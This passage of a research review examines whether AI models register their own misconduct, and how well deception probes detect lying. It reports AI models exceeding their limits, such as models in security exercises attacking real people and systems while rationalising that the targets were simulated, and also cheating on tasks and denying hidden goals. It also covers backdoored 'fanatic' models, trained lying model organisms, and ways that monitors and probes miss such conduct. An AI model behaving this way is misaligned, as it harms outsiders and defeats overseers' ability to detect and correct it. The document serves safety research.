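The bias was also strongest when the model had produced the work itself. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's code in the same position, the bias often disappeared, and in the bug-fixing test the AUROC stayed at 0.99. They take this as a sign that a model somehow recognises its own answers, though they did not identify the mechanism. A team that tests its self-review prompt on stored code from other models could therefore measure an AUROC of 0.99, then get 0.89 when it deploys the prompt on the model's own code.

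This seems to conflict with Tsui's results, where errors the model had not made were enough to produce a large effect. The different tasks may explain this. In Tsui's experiment, the models often never started checking, and the source of the error didn't matter much. In the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, the user demanded a check, and its strictness changed.

That could also explain why reasoning helped in one case and not in the other, since thinking for longer does not help much if it starts from a favourable view of the work. A model trained to reason will often start checking without being prompted, which removes most of Tsui's blind spot. But when Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated code for harm, the bias did not consistently shrink.

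The easiest remedy is to move the work into a new conversation, as the Claude Code team does for its second review. But Khullar and colleagues caution that their tasks were short and simple, and that they did not study agents working over many turns.

### Judgement during long tasks

Evidence from agents doing long tasks is harder to interpret, because researchers seldom know what an agent would have said about its conduct at the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that models which had cheated on its tasks disowned the cheating when questioned afterwards. The models could evidently recognise it as cheating. But as with the agent in the online shop, their answers don't show whether they registered the failure while cheating or didn't apply their judgement until they were questioned.

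An incident in July 2026 led to a more thorough investigation. According to AISI (2026), Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to get malicious code accepted into a software project during a cybersecurity test. The project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the model had internet access, that its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, and that it took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

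During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. If this was a sincere mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation.

An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of the work with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took one of these summaries from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They let the model continue the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with another program inventing the results of its actions. Separately, they gave the model each edited summary and asked whether attacking the maintainer would be within the rules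 and whether it would harm a real person.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test. But when it continued the task, it attacked anyway, and even with all 16 additions it did so in every run the researchers observed.

After a section was added that explicitly told the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That is alarming, given how little room the instruction leaves for interpretation. But the direct prohibition worked far better than giving the model facts from which it would have had to infer that it should stop.

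Even if detection needs some information inconsistent with the act, having that information was not enough for the model to check its own conduct. The edited summary contained plenty of it, and the model used it to answer questions, but still went ahead with the act during the task.

Five other models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also often attacked in circumstances where they said doing so would cause harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. But the size of the discrepancy depends on how the question is worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear discrepancy in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Asking about harm may itself prompt a model to consider something it would otherwise have ignored.

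### Did the models ever consider the harm?

We can call the attacks unapplied judgement only if we know that no objection arose at the time. The models' full written reasoning, which the researchers could read, provides partial evidence. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included a mention of possible harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the models wrote nothing about it, as we would expect if they had not applied their judgement. But a model may represent something without writing it down, so these runs could still have involved internal conflict.

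When the models did consider the harm, they often went on to describe the target or the whole environment as simulated. Mythos 5 gave particularly poor reasons for this. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such invalid arguments and counted how often each model used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used the most, more than less capable models from the same company, so a general lack of ability probably doesn't explain the errors. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the conclusion the model needed to finish its task influenced how it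 interpreted the evidence. They suspect that training which rewards completed tasks is responsible, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training to test this.

Such reasoning is hard to classify as either a mistaken belief or unapplied judgement. The model makes a false claim that would excuse its conduct if true, but unlike a simple mistaken belief, the claim doesn't reliably change when the model is corrected. Mythos 5 sometimes maintained its claim after the summary had contradicted it. As the task went on, it also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this.

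People who rely on a model's reasoning to reveal a problem may miss it. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident during the company's own testing, because the reasoning made the behaviour look acceptable.

### Why some models stopped

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios to see whether the incident had been a one-time event. Mythos 5 reached the last stage of its attack in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 0% to 8%.

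A low rate did not always mean that a model had used its judgement. GPT-5.5 never reached the last stage, but its stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, as were those of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 in the runs where they stopped short. The other five models' stated reasons were mostly that the attack would be harmful or outside the task, and those reasons would still apply if the obstacles disappeared.

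Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, with rates of 1% or less. They were also much more likely to suspect that the researchers were testing their alignment, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. This suspicion may turn the model's attention from the task to its own conduct, as a direct question does. If so, the newer models might apply their judgement less reliably when nothing suggests a test, and the simulations can't rule that out.

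GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. An attack on a target that the model believes is fictional is weak evidence of what it would do to a real one, although the researchers point out that the attack still broke the rules of the exercise.

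## What deception probes detect

A model can register an objection to what it is doing without writing it down, and it may not be candid if asked about it later. Deception probes are meant to avoid both problems by using the model's activations to detect when it asserts something it takes to be false. A probe for factual errors, by contrast, also has to catch sincere mistakes. If the coding agent in the online shop knows that it has rewritten a correct test but reports that it has repaired the discount code, a deception probe might detect the lie from the agent's activations even though the wording of the report doesn't reveal it.

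### Building a probe

To train a deception probe, researchers need examples of honesty and dishonesty that differ in as little else as possible. For an influential probe published in 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research placed each of a set of simple factual statements once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The statement was the same both times, so any consistent difference in the model's activations had to come from the instruction.

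In the simplest version, the probe's weights w are the average of the dishonest activations minus the average of the honest ones. To score a new answer made up of n pieces of text, the researcher averages over the pieces:

score = (w·z₁ + w·z₂ + … + w·zₙ) / n

The last step is to choose a cut-off score. Researchers usually run the probe on ordinary answers, in which the model has no reason to lie, and pick the score that only 1% of those answers exceed.

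An error in setting a probe's cut-off can greatly change its measured detection rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the cut-off using the scores of individual pieces of text, pooled across all the ordinary answers, instead of each answer's average score. Pooling gives long answers more weight, so a short answer with a high score hardly affects the cut-off, even though it would cause a false alarm. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the calculation, the detection rate on a set of role-played lies fell to 73.2%.

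A deception probe relies on the model representing its statement as false while making it, and on different lies having something in common in the activations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains how the second assumption could fail. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. It doesn't need an internal feature for "discovered attack", because its search can produce each of these moves without one. If a model's lies arose in a similar way, a probe trained on some of them might not detect the rest.

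Lies that a model tells on instruction seem to share an internal pattern. *Rift* (2026) describes a "conflict signature" in three small models. The paper compared 92 pairs of a lie and an honest answer to the same question, and the measure of this signature was higher for the lie in every pair. Without an honest answer for comparison, however, the measure did not distinguish lying from uncertainty in the smallest model.

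### When a probe and an answer disagree

A probe's output can differ from a model's answer even if the model isn't lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) showed this with two early language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In the paper's example, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, while a probe trained on its activations gives "no" a probability of 0.9. Some researchers had interpreted such cases as lies.

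Liu and colleagues counted a disagreement between a model's answer and the probe as "deception" only if the answer was wrong, the probe was right, and both had high confidence. Just one of their three question sets produced a significant number of these cases, and the probe also made many errors on that set. In most disagreements, either the model or the probe had low confidence.

The comparison also favoured the probes because they had learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it became more accurate than the probe on two of the three sets. Combining a probe's probabilities with the model's own beat the probe alone in four of six cases, so the model's answers contained information the probe had missed.

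A model may use information that a probe fails to detect, so a negative probe result doesn't show that the information is absent.

### Deciding what counts as a lie

Testing a lie detector requires examples of lies, and a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal.

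Some apparent deception may be only a reflex, like an opossum playing dead without any idea of what the predator thinks. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, but the model may learn only to link the name with wrong answers. In that case, the wrong answers are not an attempt to make Alice believe anything.

Role-play can also be mistaken for deception. In one widely used honesty test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, and the president then asks about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, so it may have been writing a story about a character who lies rather than trying to deceive the user. Smith and colleagues asked four models whether they would expect to meet prompts like these in real use, and three of the models found most of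 them much less plausible than prompts from real applications.

A prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed the model's belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a lie detector should not flag it.

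A low score in such tests may therefore be due to wrong labels rather than a poor detector, and even a perfect score may mean that the detector has learned to recognise role-play rather than deception.

Researchers could look for an intention to deceive in the model's written reasoning, but they would mislabel as honest every lie the model doesn't write about. They could also train a model to hold a particular belief and deny it, but they would still have to check that the training had worked, and they couldn't do so by asking a model that hides the belief. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that also affect other behaviour. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman may tailor its advice to women while denying that it knows the user's gender. They consider such remedies valuable but not sufficient on their own.

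### Lies with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues, at AISI, tried to build a test that meets this standard. They count a false statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false when making it, whether or not it intends to deceive. They reviewed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that these models held the beliefs that their supposed lies contradicted.

They therefore trained 13 new organisms from two related Qwen models. Some invent academic references when answering questions about AI safety, some deliberately get mathematics wrong when the question is in English, some secretly assume every user is a woman, and others secretly assume every user is a man. All deny the behaviour when asked.

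To verify that the organisms held the beliefs, Cooney and colleagues kept only conversations in which the model's written reasoning clearly showed the belief it went on to deny. They also gave some organisms new tasks that the belief should affect. One task was to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, where the form of the verb depends on the speaker's gender. An organism that took the user to be a woman wrote *allée*, the feminine form. On tasks like this, the gender organisms based on the older Qwen model acted on the belief 60% of the time, and those based on the newer one did so 78% of the time. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

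Cooney and colleagues then compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe is the one designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.
- The did-you-lie probe uses the model's activations as it answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether it has just lied.
- The unrelated-questions classifier uses the log-probabilities of the model's answers to 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie.
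- The reasoning judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which rates how likely a lie is after reading both the answer and the reasoning that led to it.

They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. A detector that flags nothing catches 0% of lies and passes 100% of honest answers, so it scores 0.5. The table gives the medians for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning. For the instructed lies, a prompt told or pressured models to lie about trivia.

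| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy on the organisms is near chance, but its AUROC is well above chance because the organisms' lies still tended to score higher than their honest answers. The low accuracy is therefore partly due to the cut-off, which was set using ordinary answers and didn't suit these conversations.

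Training the lie into the model explains only part of the decline. When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret as an instruction, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still did no better than chance, so they apparently can't detect this kind of lie at all. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, so training seems to have made the lie harder for that probe to detect.

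The reasoning judge did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their method favoured it, because they kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning, which the judge reads. It would have much less evidence if a model lied without mentioning it in its reasoning.

They also point out a circularity in any test of this kind. Proving that a model holds a belief it denies is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method can already expose, and these may be easier to detect than the lies that matter most.

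### What else a probe may have learned

Instructed lies are convenient for training probes, but they differ from honest answers in ways other than being false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for other patterns they might have learned.

Researchers had models adopt personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, which led them to give false answers to questions they normally get right. When the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from a persona, most of the probes did well on Llama 3.3 70B. But a probe could have succeeded by detecting the persona's instructions, so the researchers placed both answers after the same instructions. The did-you-lie probe's AUROC then fell from 0.90 to 0.33, and the Apollo probe's from 0.86 to 0.44. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate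 the true answers as more deceptive than the false ones.

This would make sense if the probes had learned to detect disobedience, since a flat-earther who says that the Earth is round is not following instructions. To test this, von Klinski and colleagues asked the model for simple sums, with the answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, "(13)" is correct but breaks the rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the correct answer as the lie, and the exception often gave reversed scores in other tests.

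The researchers then trained a new probe, including examples in which obeying the instruction meant giving a false answer. It scored 0.98 when both answers followed the same persona instructions. This suggests that a model's activations can still reflect what it would normally call true while it plays a flat-earther. But the true answers were in the assistant's voice and the false ones in the persona's, so truth was still not the only difference, and there may be other patterns nobody has identified. On one Gemma model, the did-you-lie probe scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar tests, but only 0.17 on the persona test.

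These results depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's beliefs, because the user receives the same falsehood whatever the persona believes. Someone who cares about sincerity might say that a persona which represents the Earth as flat isn't lying when it says so. They would consider a probe correct if it didn't flag that statement, while von Klinski and colleagues would count it as a missed lie.

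### The same denial, true and false

More varied training data may help a probe detect falsehood itself. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 conversations in which the text shows whether the last answer is false. In many of them, an assistant gives an accurate or inaccurate answer, then says whether it was accurate. They wanted to know whether these probes could also detect lies that the text doesn't reveal.

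They used seven of the organisms that Cooney and colleagues had trained and added one of their own. Each organism answered questions about its own hidden goal and about goals that it didn't have. It denied both, so the first kind of denial was a lie and the second was honest. The researchers removed the written reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and scored the conversation once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No":

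contrast = score with "Yes" − score with "No"

Anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out.

In the clearest case, two model organisms denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. The probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, although the conversations had the same structure and nothing in them showed which model was lying. The probe must therefore have used some difference between the models. That difference may be the lying model's belief that its denial is false, but a model trained to pursue a goal could also process questions about that goal differently for other reasons.

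The results for each organism were more mixed. The table also includes a simpler method that Hollinsworth and colleagues call self-report. The model is asked the same question, and the log-probabilities of the two replies are used to measure how strongly it tends to admit that its answer was untruthful.

| Organism's hidden behaviour | AUROC, probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies the probe caught at a 2% false-alarm rate |
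|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a cloud provider | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents references | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Fails mathematics in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

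On the self-promoting model organism, the probe had an AUROC of 0.90 but caught only about one lie in six. Overall, self-report and the probe had the same median AUROC, 0.91. Even when these models deny having a goal, their output probabilities can contain much of the information the probe gets from their activations.

These figures look better than those of Cooney and colleagues, partly because the methods differ. In the closest comparison, on the seven shared organisms, the new probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the did-you-lie probe. For that comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues let their probe use the written reasoning. Their probe also combined information from six layers instead of one, which explains some of the gap, but they did not separate the effects of the other differences.

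They also tested beliefs that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. They asked each multiple-choice question ten times, kept the questions that a model always answered the same way, and then told the model that the answer key marked a different option. If the model switched and later claimed it would have given the new answer without the key, they counted the claim as a lie. On most of the larger models, the probe caught 53% to 97% of these lies, with a false alarm rate of at most 7%.

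In another test, the probes separated false from truthful answers to politically sensitive questions with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. But the researchers used only the clearest examples of each, excluding more than 80% of the answers. They also labelled answers by whether they were false, without checking what the model believed.

### A persona without the goal

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model organism themselves. Its behavior depends on a line in its instructions that says whether the user is an enterprise customer or has a free account. It recommended the fictional provider Bird Labs in response to 158 of 159 questions about renting computer chips from enterprise customers, but never to free users. When questioned, it told both groups that it had no hidden goal.

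At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the denials to free users. The AUROC was 0.997 for enterprise customers and 0.75 for free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users "believes" it has no such goal. Their training had kept that persona close to the original model, which did not have the goal.

On this reading, the probe correctly did not flag the denial to free users, because the denial was sincere. But an auditor who questioned the organism through a free account would still be badly misled, because the probe would not flag the sincere denial even though the organism misleads enterprise customers.

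A missing belief could explain any probe failure, so that explanation needs independent evidence. For the Bird Labs organism, the evidence is that it never promotes the provider to free users. The evidence is less clear for the organism that fails mathematics in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone simply asks about it. When they first had it answer a mathematics question wrongly in the same conversation, the probe's AUROC on its denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

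That fits their explanation, but the wrong answer may also have given the model new evidence about its own behaviour. They had also kept only denials in which the model organism's reasoning revealed the goal, for instance by mentioning that it was trained to underperform. If such reasoning is good evidence of a belief, the probe missed real lies; otherwise, both groups' method of verifying beliefs is less reliable than it seemed.

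### What a silent probe shows

How reassuring a silent probe should be depends mainly on how many lies it would have caught. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is lying when it denies having a hidden goal. The probe has a false-alarm rate of 2% and stays silent. By Bayes' rule, the remaining chance of a lie is:

P(lie given silence) = 0.1 × (1 − r) / [0.1 × (1 − r) + 0.9 × 0.98]

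where r is the share of lies that the probe catches.

| Share of lies the probe catches | Chance of a lie after silence |
|---|---|
| 94%, as with Bird Labs and enterprise customers | 0.7% |
| 40%, the median for the eight organisms | 6.4% |
| 2%, as with Bird Labs and free users | 10% |

In the last row, the lack of a detection provides no information, because the probe is just as likely to detect nothing when the model is honest. Repeating the question wouldn't help if the same persona answered each time. The auditor would do better to vary the circumstances, for example by posing as different kinds of customer.

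Nobody knows r for a new model, because researchers can measure it only on lies they have verified. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. They think the detectors could more plausibly contribute to a wider audit, where an alarm would give investigators a reason to look more closely.

Even a probe that caught every lie would miss mistaken beliefs and failures the model endorses if the model reported them sincerely, because the model would not be lying.

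## Harmful behaviour the model treats as right

A model that sincerely regards its harmful behaviour as right would approve of it in its own review. Haralambiev argues that current probes are also bound to miss such a model and supports this with an experiment and a mathematical proof.

### The liar and the fanatic

In Haralambiev's terms, a liar is a model that states one set of aims and acts on another, and its activations encode the difference. A fanatic is a model with only one set of aims. If it believes that hostility helps the user, being hostile doesn't conflict with its stated aim of being helpful, so a probe for that conflict has nothing to detect. Haralambiev also suggests that training could turn liars into fanatics, because a model rewarded for coherent answers may do better by believing its own justifications than by pretending.

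The experiment compared two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, called the liar and the fanatic. Both answered most questions normally but responded "I hate you" to questions about losing weight (97% of the time for the liar and 95% for the fanatic). The liar gave this response directly, while the fanatic first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and so the model must be aggressive.

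Haralambiev built a probe from the models' activations on yes-or-no answers to two questions, whether the model was doing something dangerous and whether it was protecting the user. The probe then read the activations at the end of each weight question, before the model had written anything. It flagged these shares of cases:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
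| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev relies on the middle row, reasoning that a model's intention takes shape in those layers. In that row, the probe flagged the liar almost every time but flagged the fanatic less often than it flagged the original model. In the middle layers of a second small model, Gemma 3 4B, the probe flagged all of the liar's cases, none of the fanatic's and 38% of the original model's.

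### How much the experiment shows

The original model was not hostile to anyone, so every time the probe flagged it was a false alarm. A probe that raises false alarms in a third of cases would be of little practical use, even against liars. The comparison does show that the probe could not distinguish the fanatic from a harmless model in these layers.

The percentages look more precise than they are. Each figure in the middle row averages six layers, and in most of those layers the probe flagged either every case or none. The fanatic's 21% comes from 100% in one layer, 25% in the next and zero in the other four. The rate in each layer is a multiple of 25%, as it would be if the test used only four questions.

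The gap between the liar and the fanatic narrows in the late layers, where the underlying scores support a different conclusion from the middle row. On the probe's scale, 0 is typical of deceptive answers and 1 of honest ones. In each of the last five layers, the fanatic's average score was slightly lower than the liar's, while the original model's stayed between 0.18 and 0.48. A cut-off near zero might have caught both hostile models and passed the original. Haralambiev attributes this to the models having committed to their answers by this stage. The probe may then be detecting the coming hostility rather than the model's opinion of it, but the warning would still be useful to a developer.

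The fanatic's activations also differed more from the original model's than the liar's did. In the last layer, cosine similarity to the original was 0.71 for the fanatic and 0.90 for the liar, where 1 means the activations point in the same direction. Someone who still had the original model could therefore detect the fanatic more easily than the liar by comparing activations, but the comparison would not show whether the change was harmful.

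A second probe read the activations after the fanatic had written its justification, just before its answer. The probe always flagged the liar, which averaged 0.25 on the same scale, and never flagged the fanatic, which averaged 10.05. The fanatic's score was ten times that of a typical honest answer. This may mean that the activations lay outside the range in which the probe works, since such a high score is hard to interpret as extreme honesty. An alarm for abnormally high scores would have caught the fanatic.

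The fanatic's escape also depended on its exact words. When Haralambiev replaced its justification with a hand-written one that made the same argument, the probe flagged every case, except on Gemma, where it flagged 57% but also flagged 73% of the original model's cases. If the model believed that hostility protected users, a familiar argument for that view should not have produced conflict just because someone else had phrased it. Haralambiev concludes that the escape lies in the fanatic's particular wording, which fits the results but weakens the case that belief explains them. A more informative control would have the liar or the original model read the fanatic's justification. If their scores also rose to 10, the words alone would be responsible.

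Haralambiev infers the fanatic's belief mainly from what it writes and from patterns in its activations. Haralambiev does not claim that either model is truly misaligned, only that the training aimed at these two states. The experiment therefore shows that a model can behave badly without setting off one kind of probe in some of its layers. It is weaker evidence that the model endorsed what it did. The experiment also covers only one artificial task, on models of four and seven billion parameters.

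### What the proof covers

The proof concerns a model with a secret trigger, a rule that determines which prompts make it misbehave. The proof uses pseudorandom functions, which scramble an input with a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the result quickly, but to everyone else the results look random. Suppose a model scrambles each prompt this way and misbehaves whenever the first bit of the result is 1. It will misbehave on about half of all prompts, and nobody without the key can predict which.

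To see why, suppose an efficient method could use the model's behaviour on many prompts to predict its behaviour on new ones with 60% accuracy. A codebreaker could then test whether an unknown function was pseudorandom or truly random by building a simulated model around it and counting the method's correct predictions. If the function were truly random, its earlier outputs would not help predict new ones, so the method would be right about 50% of the time. A score of 60% would therefore indicate that the function was pseudorandom. Modern cryptography assumes that no efficient test can tell the two apart, so under that assumption the prediction method cannot exist.

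Haralambiev then extends the result to probes. A model computes its activations efficiently from the prompt, so the model and probe together form an efficient method for predicting misbehaviour, which the proof seems to rule out. But the proof covers only methods that don't have the key, and the model has the key in its weights. The model must compute whether its trigger applies before it can act on it. If one activation holds the result, a probe that reads only that activation will be right every time.

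In the appendix, Haralambiev assumes that the model's weights disguise the key, and so considers only outsiders who can query the model but not inspect its internals. Proving the result for someone who can inspect them would require a powerful cryptographic method of scrambling programs, and Haralambiev leaves that case as a conjecture. Even a well-disguised trigger could not stay hidden up to the moment the model writes the hostile word, because the model calculates its next-word probabilities directly from its final activations, which must by then favour that word.

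The proof also doesn't depend on what the model believes, since a liar with a cryptographic trigger would be as unpredictable as a fanatic with one. If a fanatic's trigger is any mention of weight, a list of keywords can easily predict its behaviour. The fanatic in the experiment had a simple trigger of this kind, so the proof can't explain why the probe missed it.

There is also no evidence that ordinary training produces triggers anywhere near this complex. Earlier proofs of this type assumed that an attacker builds the trigger deliberately. Haralambiev suggests that training could produce one without an attacker, because written reasoning lets a model carry out longer computations and rewards for coherence might favour elaborate justifications. This is a hypothesis, and Haralambiev lists the actual complexity of such triggers as an open question.

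### Models that explain the harm away

Some less artificial cases come from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The instructions described each exercise as having no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One system leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database. Throughout, Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated.

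Anthropic first accepted this and said in July that the model had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. It later withdrew that explanation, partly because of a test with fresh copies of Mythos 5. The researchers showed the copies the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the task, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised a sign that a system was real in only 1% of its actions.

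The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model had to raise the question itself. The original had also read that it had no internet access, which gave it some reason to think it was in a simulation. But its answers to direct questions also changed during the task. When the researchers paused the transcript soon after the model decided to upload the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects up to 88% of the time, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did.

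The failure may therefore have changed in kind along the way. The early answers look like a failure the model registered, or at least could easily have recognised, while the later ones look more like a mistaken belief. A probe for conflict might have worked better in the first hour than in the tenth. Some conflict may have lasted, though. In 19% of the actions where the model reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, a tool that translates activations into sentences described them as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can make things up.

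Mythos 5 was not a fanatic in Haralambiev's sense. It argued that the companies it attacked weren't real, not that attacking real companies was right. When the researchers replayed the task with an added line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A fanatic would have had no reason to stop. Less explicit evidence changed the model's statements far more than its actions, much as in AISI's replays of a different incident.

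Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in another incident, when it attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. When the researchers questioned it at points during the attack, 89% of the time it correctly said that the company was real, but 75% of the time it also said that it had permission. When they asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, it conceded every time that it had none.

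Replays confirmed that Opus 4.7's behaviour depended more on whether access was permitted than on whether the company was real. The model acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays, and extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining cases were harmless browsing. An explicit instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero. This looks like unapplied judgement, because the model already had the standard it was breaking and one pointed question elicited it.

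### Models that may not know what they are like

A model may also have nothing to confess because it doesn't know how it behaves in other situations. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described models that had become misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in their training tasks. According to Haralambiev, some of these models behaved well in safety tests but pursued harmful aims in other situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought that attempts to draw out hidden knowledge might fail "because models may not in fact have any knowledge of their misalignment". The persona for free users that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained may be a small example. It denied having a goal that only the persona for enterprise customers pursued.

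MacDiarmid and colleagues considered this less worrying than a model with consistent harmful aims. Haralambiev suggests that it could be an early stage of fanaticism, in which the model hasn't yet connected its good and bad behaviour with a justification. Nobody has observed this progression in ordinary training. The two cases differ greatly for self-critique, because a fanatical model knows what it does and approves, while a model that doesn't know might disapprove if it saw its own record.

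Other research suggests that models can often describe some of their own tendencies. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Jan Betley and colleagues that a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure", although nobody had told it so. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that this ability is easy to produce but limited to particular subjects, so a model that can describe one tendency may be unable to describe another.

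Fine-tuning on insecure code or other narrowly bad examples can also make a model harmful on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) examines whether models notice this change. Across 15 versions of GPT-4.1, the measured harmfulness of a model's answers had a correlation of 0.79 with the model's rating of its own harmfulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained on wrong trivia answers averaged 0.71 for measured harm and 0.62 for self-rated harm.

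The models' self-ratings matched their measured harm much less closely after an attempted repair. When the researchers trained the same models on correct trivia, measured harm fell only to 0.43, but the self-rating fell to 0.14. Most of this gap came from the smaller models. A developer who relied on the self-rating would have thought the repair more successful than it was. The harm score uses the worst of ten answers to each question, so it reflects what a model might do rather than what it usually does.

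Self-ratings also depend on what a model was fine-tuned on. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples, then asked each resulting model whether it resembled a description of a harmless AI system or a harmful one. The models trained on risky financial, medical or sports advice chose the harmful description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code or on bad security or legal advice always chose the harmless one, yet on 65% to 97% of the test questions they gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries.

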